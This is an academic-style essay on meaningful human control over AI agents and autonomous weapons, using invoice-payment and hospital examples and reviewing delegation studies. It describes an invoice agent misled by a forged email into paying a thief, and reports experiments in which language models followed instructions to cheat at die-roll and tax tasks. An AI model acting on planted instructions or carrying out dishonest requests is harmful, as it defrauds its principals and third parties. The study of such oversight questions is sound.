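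### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

People often describe human control by the person's role in the machine's decisions. She is in the loop if the machine waits for her approval, on the loop if it acts while she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if she neither approves its actions nor watches them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that such terms have become "vexingly ambiguous".

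Terms such as "in the loop" can also be misleading. Suppose the director has a clerk approve every payment. The clerk is in the loop, but his screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount. If a thief has replaced the supplier's account number with his own, the clerk will approve the payment.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why being in the loop is not enough to give a person meaningful control. She may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. She may lack information or have no real alternatives, as when her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. She may also be unable to react properly in the time available, or not know what the system can and can't do. Being in the driver's seat did not prevent a man's death in 2016, when his car, in autonomous mode, misidentified a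 large white truck as part of the sky.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these arrangements can fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law may then make him a scapegoat. It recommends that the law treat different arrangements differently. The clerk's case shows why, because adding him gave the director someone to blame for a theft without making the theft any less likely.

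In war, speed makes it harder to keep a human in the loop. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that greater autonomy changes the pace of military decisions and who or what makes them, and can erode the human role in them. For much the same reason, Sparrow expected armies to remove the person who approves attacks.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments discussed the idea in meetings under the United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. By November 2015, nine states had called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons,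 according to Human Rights Watch.

Other governments and organisations chose different wording. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) recounts that the American directive of 2012 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that requirement by exercising judgment before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Whether that ban applies depends on the target, so there is no need to measure control.

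Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control before anyone had worked out what it required. Some scholars think commanders keep control if they plan an attack properly under NATO's existing targeting procedures. Others insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A treaty that required meaningful human control would permit many more weapons under the first interpretation than under the second.

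*Meaningful human command* (2023) calls the term contentious and asks whether anyone can control very fast weapons in this way. It explores letting commanders use directives set before deployment to limit what the weapon may do. This would suit a missile that has seconds to respond, but the commander would have to foresee situations like Sparrow's example, in which soldiers lay down their weapons.

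### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing definition. They started from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions if they can recognise reasons and respond to them. A woman driving to work controls the car in this sense if she would stop for a child in the road, even if she cannot escape the causes of her behaviour. On this theory, people do not automatically lose control of a task when they hand part of it to a machine.

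They set two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, people must always be able to trace its actions to at least one person involved in its design or operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must understand what the system can do and be suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for it.

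Neither condition specifies how often a person must intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore think designers can and should combine high autonomy with human control. *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies tracking to people and machine together, so a person can supply some of the responsiveness the machine lacks.

### An agent that pays invoices

The director has told the invoice agent to pay the firm's bills on time and to take any discount for paying early. The agent checks each invoice against the order and the delivery note, and pays about six hundred invoices a month.

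In March, an email that seems to come from the firm's printer gives new bank details. The agent updates its records and sends £18,000 to a thief. The agent is responding to the director's reasons, since she wants the printer to be paid. It fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the fact that someone else wrote the email.

A steel supplier offers two per cent off for payment within ten days, and on Tuesday the agent pays the supplier £90,000. The invoice is genuine, the amount is correct and the director did ask for discounts, but the payment leaves the firm unable to pay its wages on Friday. The director wanted discounts so that the firm would be better off, and the agent followed her instruction without responding to the reason for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes this kind of failure, in which a system tracks people's immediate reasons perfectly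 but not their more distant ones.

Some reasons are also better than others. Suppose the director is annoyed with a caterer who complained, and orders the agent to pay him two months late. An agent that obeys is responding to her actual reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* sets out an argument that meaningful control also requires the system to respond to the reasons she ought to act on. But if the agent overrode her and paid the caterer on time, many people would say she had lost control of it. It would be safer for the agent to object and leave the decision to her, even though the caterer might then be paid late.

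The firm also fails the tracing condition. The director knows that staff change suppliers' bank details when they get an email, but not that a well-written email can fool the agent. The developer's engineers know that it can, but they have never seen the firm's procedures. Together they know enough to prevent the theft, but neither knows enough alone. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven designed their account for systems that involve many people, and that it is enough if some of them meet the conditions, but in this case nobody does.

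The director could fix this by having the accounts manager test the agent with false invoices for a month and giving her the power to change its rules. A trainee who found the same weakness but had no authority to fix it would not be enough. The manager might then let the agent pay most invoices on its own, but make it hold any payment to a new account and any that would leave too little for wages. She might look at only fifteen payments a month, compared with the clerk's six hundred, but she would have much more control than he did.

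### Control gaps

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed meaningful human control partly to prevent responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, accept the need for such control but deny that these gaps exist. They argue that if blame is fitting, someone has a reason to blame, and that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. Blame therefore cannot be both fitting and impossible.

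That argument succeeds only against people who claim that blame really is fitting. It does not refute Da Silva's definition, because he allows that people may intuitively expect too much responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) would keep part of the idea by dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks see the real problem as a control gap, a term they have used since 2023. They distinguish causal control, which an agent has over whatever it brings about, from moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it ought to have. A machine that can't have moral control should at least behave as if it did.

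Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a drunk driver. He can still steer, but he is slow to notice reasons to brake and slow to act on them, so he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her has no control gap. They conclude that an agent has a control gap exactly when it poses morally unacceptable risks to others. They think the acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we forgive people for some ordinary failings.

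A control gap can exist without causing an accident. The invoice agent had one from the day the firm installed it, months before the thief sent his email. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to prevent or close such gaps, and are in principle to blame for leaving one open, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

One way to close the gap is to make the machine a real moral agent, but nobody in the finance office can do that. Another is to give its operators meaningful human control, so they can correct its decisions. People can also reduce the risk, so that the machine needs less moral control. Engineers could make the payment software reject anything over £5,000, or the bank could hold payments to new payees for a day so the firm can recall them. Regulators could restrict where people use a machine, as they do with drones near built-up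 areas.

A £5,000 limit would have stopped the theft even if nobody in the firm understood how the agent read its emails. It would also have stopped the agent from paying the steel supplier too early. But it would block genuine invoices over the limit, so someone would have to pay those by hand.

Defining a control gap by risk makes the idea rather broad. A delivery robot whose battery might catch fire poses an unacceptable risk, but not because it responds badly to reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could avoid this by counting only risks that come from an agent's decisions. They would still need a standard of acceptable risk, which for AI agents is as unsettled as the standard of reasonable care.

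### What delegation does to people

Some critics are more concerned about the people who delegate. In *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI*, Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock (2026) argue that because AI agents can do more kinds of things than earlier AI, they affect human autonomy more and entangle people more deeply with technology.

People can lose control of an agent through entanglement, even if the agent itself does not change. After two years with the invoice agent, the firm's clerk has left, suppliers have adapted their invoices to suit the agent, and nobody keeps the old ledger. The director can still switch the agent off, but the firm would then be unable to pay anyone for weeks, so in practice she will not.

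People also lose skills that they stop using. A clerk who had handled the printer's invoices for ten years might have noticed that the March email did not sound like him. Most people accept some loss of skill, such as being slow at long division, in exchange for a useful tool, but the loss matters more when they need the skill to check the tool. If the accounts manager retires and her successor reads only the agent's monthly summary, the firm will no longer meet the tracing condition, even though the agent works as before.

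Losing the ability to check invoices does little harm to personal autonomy, because few people's values or aims depend on it. Delegation is more worrying when an agent influences those values. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents that adapt to one user may reinforce that user's prejudices by selecting information that confirms them. A man who lets an agent choose his news and answer his friends may come to hold opinions that he would reject if he saw how he had acquired them, which would violate the authenticity condition.

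Paul Formosa argued in 2021 that autonomous machines can also increase human autonomy. If a paralysed man has a robot that brings him a drink when he asks, he no longer has to wait for his carer. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a blind person through busy staircases. Such machines help more when they have more functional autonomy, since a guide that had to keep asking its blind user what was ahead would be useless.

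Formosa accepted that the same technology can reduce people's autonomy if it is badly designed or used. His reply refutes the claim that delegation always makes people less autonomous, but it does not show that the man whose agent chooses his news keeps his autonomy. It suggests that this depends on whether the agent helps him pursue aims he already has or gradually replaces them.

### Whether more autonomy means less control

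Mitchell and colleagues treat autonomy and human control as opposites, so that people lose control as they grant an agent more autonomy. This is true by definition for control over individual steps. If the director chose every payment herself, the agent would have no functional autonomy in choosing them.

But people usually care more about controlling results than about controlling each action. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand report Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. A firm that pays every invoice by hand, always late and without knowing its bank balance, controls each payment but has little control over its money. An agent that paid on time and kept enough back for wages would give the firm's director more of the control she wants.

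Reducing a machine's autonomy can also leave no one in control, as happened with the Uber test car. Its software could not brake hard by itself, and a person could not reliably have taken over in the one second left.

American policy on cars reflects this disagreement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* reports that the federal Department of Transportation stopped assuming that automated vehicles need human control, while many states still wanted a person in control and some passed laws requiring safety drivers. The tracking condition is a better test than the presence of a driver, because one can ask whether a car, with or without a driver, responds to a child in the road. Researchers also need to separate control from the feeling of control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) set out to compare drivers' sense of control with objective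 measures of how they interacted with partly automated cars.

In commercial products, autonomy also tends to increase along with ability and access, which makes autonomy by itself look more dangerous than it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Access can also be limited separately. For example, the director could let the invoice agent work for a month without help but give it an account that holds only £10,000.

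Mitchell and colleagues are right that control becomes harder to keep as people give agents vaguer jobs. To pay invoices well, an agent has to respond to a few reasons, most of which the accounts manager could write down. An agent told to "manage the firm's finances" would also have to decide whether to drop a struggling supplier or borrow against the building. The director may not know her own reasons about such matters until someone asks. She could still meet the tracking condition, but that would take her much more work, and firms often buy agents to save work.

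They are also right that people need "the ability to say 'no'". The director most needs to stop an agent when it has ceased to respond to her reasons, so she can't rely on its responsiveness to stop it, even though an agent that responded to every relevant reason would stop whenever she had good reason to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so they could also require a means of stopping the machine that works even when tracking fails. The accounts manager may understand the invoice agent well and have set sensible rules for it, but she still needs a way to make the bank block its payments on a Friday night.

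## The case for limited autonomy

A hospital gives an AI agent two jobs on a ward. The agent reorders gloves, syringes and saline when stocks run low, without asking anyone. It also reads patients' test results and suggests changes to their medicines, but a doctor must approve each change. The agent has limited autonomy, meaning functional autonomy confined to set tasks, conditions and powers, with people answerable for the limits.

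Defenders of limited autonomy can agree with critics that the agent doesn't govern itself, that blaming it would be pointless and that someone must be able to stop it. But they deny that a machine has to be a moral agent before people can trust it with a limited choice. A guide dog, for example, is allowed to disobey its owner's command to cross the road when a car is coming. Its trainers assess how reliably it will refuse, without asking whether it understands duty.

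### What it costs to refuse machines discretion

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued in 2020 that making machines safe is not enough, and that some also need to weigh moral considerations. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, set out this case in order to reject it. A robot that never hurts anyone may still stand by while a child drowns. A robot nurse in an emergency department may have to weigh one patient's safety against another's. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses her medicine. Formosa and Ryan add that there isn't always time for a person to decide instead, as when a car has to brake in an emergency.

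Refusing a machine discretion can also be unfair. Brophy's imaginary driverless bus has to wait longer for a passenger in a wheelchair, and how much longer depends on the snow and the traffic. If a human controller had to approve every delay, the bus would run late all day. If its doors always closed after thirty seconds, it would run on time but leave some disabled passengers at the stop.

Formosa and Ryan were answering Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who pointed out that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog visits dying patients but makes no decisions about their care. Software called Corti listens to emergency calls for breathing patterns linked to heart attacks, but leaves the decision to the human operator. Sison and Redín add that machines face hard moral choices only when people decide to put them in situations that require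 such choices.

They are right that nobody has to put machines there. But keeping every choice for people has drawbacks. A nurse who must approve each box of gloves, for example, has less time for her patients. Sison and Redín suggest that a separate rescue robot could save the drowning child, so that other robots would not need moral judgement. But if two children were drowning, the rescue robot would have to choose which to reach first.

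### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen's chart, which Fossa rejected, is still useful for deciding how much discretion to give a machine. According to Yale Scientific, autonomy on this chart is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity reflects what inputs it can use to make decisions, so a hammer has neither.

A machine can have a lot of autonomy but little sensitivity to ethical considerations, or the reverse. An autopilot can fly an airliner for hours but takes no account of whether a passenger is having a heart attack. MedEthEx, a rule-based program, applied four principles of medical ethics to difficult cases, but it could only give advice.

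Wallach and Allen describe three levels of machine morality. A machine has operational morality if its designers foresaw the situations it would meet and built in the responses. In a talk, Wallach said that this works in closed settings, where designers more or less know what will happen. In open settings, designers can't predict everything, so the machine needs functional morality, the capacity to register moral considerations and respond to them itself. The highest level is full moral agency.

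Wallach gives the example of an elderly person at home who refuses the medicine a robot brings. A designer could program the robot to offer the tablets again after ten minutes, which would be operational morality. But one woman may refuse because the tablets make her dizzy, while a confused man may think he has already taken his. A robot with functional morality would not need to feel concern for either of them, but it would respond to them differently, perhaps by reporting the woman's dizziness to her doctor and showing the man his full pill box.

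In *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong*, Wallach and Allen require only that a machine monitor and regulate its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause and the duties it may neglect. Misselhorn (2022) accepts a similar standard in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*. She considers a chatbot a basic functional moral agent if it recognises a mental crisis and offers help, but she thinks it bears no moral responsibility.

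Fossa may be right that a machine can't become a full moral agent by moving up this chart. The chart still shows which machines are most dangerous, namely those with great power to act and little sensitivity to what matters. Engineers can make such a machine safer by improving its sensitivity or reducing its power. They often don't know how to improve its sensitivity, but reducing its power can be quick. For example, a hospital can remove an agent's access to the drug pumps in an afternoon.

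### Conduct as the test for deployment

Brophy argues that people should decide whether to deploy a system based on how it behaves. The system must reliably act much as a human moral agent would, but it does not need moral understanding. It must respond to morally relevant facts, accept correction and give explanations that satisfy the people affected. He calls such a system a "causal proxy for human moral action" and would require safeguards for reliability, openness to correction and public trust.

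Critics may call this moral fakery, because the system only imitates goodness. Brophy accepts the description and compares the system to an actor playing a virtuous man. He would be content with the actor as long as the actor reliably did what a virtuous man would do. Brophy also argues that safe and fair behavior matters most in dangerous settings. This is persuasive for the hospital ward, where a patient who gets the correct dose is no worse off if the software that suggested it does not care about her.

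His other replies are weaker. He cites psychologists who found that people often reach moral judgements by intuition and think of reasons afterwards. He would therefore accept "sound confabulation" from a machine, meaning a good justification for a decision that may not describe how the machine reached it. But this makes the machine harder to correct. Suppose the ward agent proposes too much of a drug because it misread the patient's weight, but explains the dose by saying that her infection is severe. Engineers who believed the explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place.

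Brophy also warns that demanding real moral understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which companies are already deploying. Such disruption wouldn't show that the demand is mistaken. Sison and Redín make a similar point about the claim that moral machines are inevitable, noting that the existence of landmines doesn't oblige any government to use them.

Brophy's test favours narrow tasks for now because the tools for measuring conduct are immature. A hospital can check a year of glove orders against what the ward used, but it would struggle to measure how well an agent handled every moral problem on the ward.

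### Whether machines could keep the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, whose "moral governor" White criticised, thinks autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He expects them to save civilian lives and help prevent atrocities. Supporters of moral machines often argue that a machine would be impartial and unemotional, so it would not feel a soldier's fear or wish for revenge.

In Arkin's design, as Misselhorn describes it, the weapon may attack only legitimate targets, and only when an attack promises a military advantage. It must minimise unnecessary suffering and harm to bystanders, and its means must be proportionate to its purpose. A "responsibility advisor" prompts the operator to accept responsibility for the operation in advance by entering a name and duty number. One person can stop an attack the system has chosen, but ordering an attack the system has rejected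 requires a second authorised person.

These controls make it easier to prevent a killing than to order one. But entering a name doesn't give the operator independent information about the target, and Misselhorn doubts that someone who depends on the system's data can always correct it. She also thinks it's unfair for the operator to take all the responsibility when the programmers' algorithms shaped the attack.

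To test Arkin's claim, researchers would have to compare machines with soldiers in the same situations, including ones where an enemy is trying to deceive them. They would need to count missed military targets as well as unlawful attacks, since a weapon that never fired would break no laws. They would also need a way to judge proportionality, because sensors cannot measure whether the military value of destroying a bridge justifies the expected civilian deaths.

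The comparison between autonomous weapons and soldiers should include soldiers assisted by the same software. If the software is good at recognising surrender, an army could use it to block shots at people who are surrendering, while soldiers still decide when to fire. That might prevent many atrocities without letting a machine choose whom to kill. Arkin would then have to show that removing the soldier's choice saves even more lives. He would also have to consider that autonomous weapons may lead to more wars by making them easier for governments to start.

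A weapon could obey the law and still kill people whom a decent soldier would spare. Alex Leveringhaus, whose argument Misselhorn discusses, gives the example of a soldier who comes across a naked enemy. The law allows the soldier to shoot, but he may see a vulnerable human being and hold his fire. Misselhorn says the freedom to hold back would not matter in this way if killing were a duty, but she argues that nobody has a moral duty to kill in war.

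### Drawing the limits

The simplest way to limit a machine is to restrict its task and setting. Robbins uses "envelopment" to mean building an environment that keeps a machine away from situations it can't handle. A dishwashing robot inside a box needs no moral judgement because it never encounters a child or a cat. AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind, made moves that its designers could not predict, but it could make them only on a Go board. For an AI agent, the limits are largely permissions. An account that can buy only three hundred listed products from two suppliers limits an agent far more than the instruction "keep the ward supplied".

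A second consideration is whether people could notice a mistake in time and undo it. Brophy would let his bus decide whether to alert the authorities when it detects an apparent theft from a bag. But he also recognises that biased data could lead it to flag people because of their race. The bus can retract a ramp it extended by mistake, but an innocent passenger can't easily undo being questioned by the police in front of his neighbours. A limit based on reversibility would let the bus control the ramp but leave a person to decide whether to alert the authorities.

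One can also limit an agent by deciding what its user must do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five roles for the user. The last column applies them to ward supplies.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | With ward supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Acts on the user's commands | Orders ten boxes of gloves when a nurse tells it to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work with the user, who can take over at any point | Drafts an order that the nurse edits |
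| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for advice and preferences | Plans the month's orders and asks which gloves staff prefer |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs approval for something risky | Orders everything but asks before spending over £500 |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the user can only watch or switch it off | Orders everything and keeps a log |

In 2018, Luciano Floridi and several co-authors proposed a more general principle called "decide to delegate". It holds that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand over, and should be able to take back any they have delegated. The principle permits a lot of autonomy. A hospital could let the agent order everything for a year, as long as the hospital had chosen to do so and could change its mind. But the hospital could lose the practical ability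 to take the ordering back, as the firm with the invoice agent did, if nobody on the staff still knew how to do it.

### What scales of autonomy leave out

Engineers have used scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank designed for controlling undersea machines remotely. The best known is SAE J3016, the engineering standard for automated driving, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watch. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4, the driver doesn't need to take over as long as the car stays within its set conditions, such as one district in good weather. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

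Unlike the driving levels, Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels do not depend on the setting. On their scale, Voyager, the Minecraft agent, is at level 5, and an agent that ran a whole hospital unsupervised would be too. A buyer can also learn more from a car's level, because everyone knows roughly what driving involves and what a crash can do. An AI agent's job could be almost anything, so its level, like its place on Mitchell's scale, is a poor guide to how much harm it could cause.

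Even for one agent, a single number can hide important differences. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues extended Sheridan and Verplank's scale across four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The ward agent gathers and analyses test results by itself, but it can't change a dose. An average score could make it look the same as an agent that does only what doctors tell it but operates the pumps directly.

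Feng's fourth level is especially uninformative, because how much an agent at that level can do alone depends on which actions need approval. An agent that asks before every change of dose could have the same level as one that asks only before doubling a dose. A level also doesn't indicate how people use the agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) warns of over-reliance even on agents with little autonomy. None of these scales measures ethical sensitivity, so a considerate agent and a reckless one can have the same level.

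### What the hospital should allow

Ordering supplies suits a machine because the task is narrow and most mistakes are easy to fix. If the agent buys too many gloves, the ward can return them or use them next month. A spending limit prevents the more expensive errors. But some supplies need more caution. If the usual tubing for the drug pumps is out of stock, the agent might order a similar kind that fits badly or that the nurses haven't used before, so it should leave that substitution to a pharmacist. It should also warn someone when stocks run dangerously low, because a patient may not be able to wait for the next delivery.

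An agent that monitors patients should need a doctor's approval to change a dose. Gentamicin, an antibiotic, can permanently damage hearing, and the risk increases when a patient's kidneys clear it too slowly. Suppose the agent detects at three in the morning that a man's kidney function has fallen, and proposes delaying his next dose. The doctor can check the result and may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples. The hospital gets most of the benefit of the agent's monitoring without letting it change treatment on its own.

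Waiting for a doctor can be dangerous too. A patient's breathing may slow after an operation while a pump is giving her morphine. Stopping the pump technically changes the dose, but a nurse can restart it in seconds, whereas a few minutes without enough oxygen can cause permanent brain damage. The hospital could reasonably let the agent pause the morphine and call a nurse, but not restart it or increase the dose.

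This permission should not extend to every drug. Some patients in intensive care need a continuous infusion of noradrenaline to maintain their blood pressure, and stopping it could kill them within minutes. Clinicians therefore have to set the limits drug by drug. The pumps should also enforce those limits by rejecting any change outside them that a doctor has not authorised, because an instruction not to change doses would work only if the agent obeyed it.

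### Judgement that rules cannot capture

Joris Graff argued in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024) that moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing what matters morally in a situation, can't be fully written into rules. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had made a related point in a 2011 online exchange with Allen. He thought that what is appropriate in one case may be wrong in another that differs only slightly, and that no rules determine when this happens. His example was negligence, which people who understand the idea can recognise case by case, though nobody has a list of criteria that settles every case.

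Allen, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, largely agreed about rules. He regarded principles such as maximising well-being as rules of thumb for what may matter. But he said he would need a much more detailed argument about the risks to be persuaded that engineers shouldn't attempt something more limited than full moral agency. Dancy himself asked less of machines than of people. He thought a wise person regrets a duty she had to neglect for a more important one, but a machine need only choose the right option.

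Graff also allows machines a role in restricted public domains, which is understandable. An office that issues parking permits, for example, should apply its published criteria consistently, and residents would rightly complain if an official made exceptions for people he felt sorry for.

Language models complicate the objection, because nobody writes the models' moral responses as rules. Brophy gave his bus scenarios to ChatGPT-4o and was impressed by its answers. But in describing the scenarios, he had already told the model what mattered, for example that a passenger needed more time or that two people might be fighting. On a real bus, the system would have to notice these things among forty passengers, which is the skill Graff is concerned with.

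Moral sensitivity matters even for an agent with narrow limits, because someone has to notice when a routine task raises a moral concern. Suppose one ward's use of sedatives doubles in a month. The agent may treat this as a reason to order more, while an experienced pharmacist would wonder whether someone was stealing the drugs or keeping patients drowsy to save work. The hospital could add a rule about sudden increases, but it would have to think of the problem first. A pharmacist should therefore review some of the agent's routine orders as well as those it flags.

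### Making things and doing right

Sison and Redín's own objection comes from Aristotle, for whom a voluntary action originates in an agent who knows what she is doing and wants to do it. They argue that a machine has no desires and no understanding of its purpose, so its operations are closer to something forced on it from outside. In their view, voluntary action belongs only to intelligent human life.

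Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, making something separate from oneself, and *praxis*, acting in a way whose value lies in the action itself. A chair is good if it is comfortable and strong, whatever the carpenter was thinking, but a gift is generous only if the giver has the right motive, and giving it helps make her a generous person. They hold that machines can only make things, so people should judge them by their products and never as good or evil.

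Their argument counts against calling the ward agent virtuous, but it does little to weaken the case for limited autonomy. They approve of deciding case by case how and where to use machines. For example, they would let a robot vacuum cleaner run with little oversight but would always keep a person in command of an autonomous weapon.

The critics' distinction can even help to set limits on a machine's autonomy. When a hospital ward needs saline by Monday, it doesn't matter how the buyer feels about ordering it. But when a frightened man refuses an operation, the way someone talks to him is part of caring for him. Even if a machine could persuade him more quickly, the hospital would still have a reason to send a nurse.

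### How limits loosen

Limits can weaken without anyone deciding to remove them. Suppose the agent proposes a thousand dose changes in its first year and the doctors reject ten. The manager sees that no patient came to harm and proposes letting the agent make routine changes by itself. But the good record depended on the doctors' checks as well as the agent's proposals, and some of the ten rejected changes might have injured patients. The hospital should count the errors that doctors caught as well as those that reached a patient.

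Doctors may also start approving proposals without reading them because nearly all are right, as the finance director might with her travel agent's list. Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals" at the fourth level. The hospital could at least specify in advance what evidence would justify giving the agent more power, and make each new permission expire after six months unless someone renews it.

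Sison and Redín think laws can keep machines' autonomy limited, and compare such limits to the ban on selling guns to children. In 2021 they observed that Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving businesses, and took this as a sign that commercial pressure was easing. Since then, driverless taxis have begun carrying paying passengers in several American cities. A good safety record can justify wider limits, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but by Floridi's principle somebody has to decide to widen them.

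## Whether people take less responsibility when they delegate to machines

Critics of machine autonomy predict that people will take less responsibility for work they hand to machines. If they are right, a finance director who tells her AI travel agent to cut costs will look less closely at how it does so, and will say afterwards that the agent chose how to do it. Defenders of limited autonomy expect her to keep treating the results as her own, at least if the firm has made clear that she answers for them.

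Psychologists have studied how people behave when they delegate, and whom observers blame when something goes wrong. Neither kind of study measures who deserves the blame. Even if the director behaved worse because the agent made it easy, and her colleagues excused her, she could still be fully to blame.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine cheats for them. Most of its 13 experiments used a game in which participants see a die roll and report the number. They earn one cent per point reported, so they can earn more by lying. Each participant saw the same ten rolls.

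In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 American adults to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to do it.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll herself | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated or always six | About 50% |
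| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those in the delegation groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. About half delegated, whichever method they were given, and they were about as honest as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. A participant who cheats by writing rules has to instruct the program to report a two as a six, but with the dial she can choose profit as the goal and let the program produce the false reports. The dial also specifies the least about how the program should reach the goal, which fits the critics' prediction.

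However, the percentages may exaggerate the difference between the methods. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who picked a setting at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. That doesn't show that anyone did so, but a fairer comparison would give every method the same proportion of honest options. The stakes were also tiny, since an honest participant earned 35 cents from the ten rolls and one who cheated as much as possible earned 60.

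The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Their experiments therefore show that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions, but not that this is because they feel less responsible.

It is also unclear how much the effect depends on delegating to a machine rather than a person. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English for both a human helper and a chatbot. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no good evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more often. In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then owed a 35 per cent tax on it, payable to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income and a human to declare 85 per cent.

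Nobody in these studies used the dial to instruct a human helper. People might shift responsibility to a human helper just as readily if they could tell him to "maximise profit" and ask no questions.

### What the helpers did with dishonest instructions

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions for the die game to 975 people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to several language models. When the instructions were to cheat completely, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed them 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time. Across the die game and the tax task, people followed only about 25 to 40 per cent of such instructions.

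The gap was smaller in the tax task, where machines hid all the income in 61 per cent of cases and people did so in 26 per cent. Both groups declared everything in 35 per cent of cases, but people often declared part of the income, which the machines rarely did.

Warnings made the models more honest overall. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models usually still cheated. A developer who relied on specific bans would have to foresee every kind of dishonesty that customers might ask for. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so AI agents in 2026 may comply more or less often.

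Because the machines obey, the behaviour of the people who instruct them matters more. If a finance director tells a machine to invent receipts, there is no human clerk who might refuse, so only the director could object.

### Whom observers blame after a crash

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct mistakes, and each could be a human or a machine.

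In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver mistakenly swerved into a pedestrian. Observers mostly blamed the backup driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, observers blamed the human more.

Participants also blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a person. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that made a mistake as the main driver scored 57 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility if its backup was human, and 68 for the same mistake if its backup was another machine.

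The extra blame for humans appeared in all five studies, but its size varied widely. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles about the crash. When 2,000 people from a nationally representative sample read such articles, it was under 3 points.

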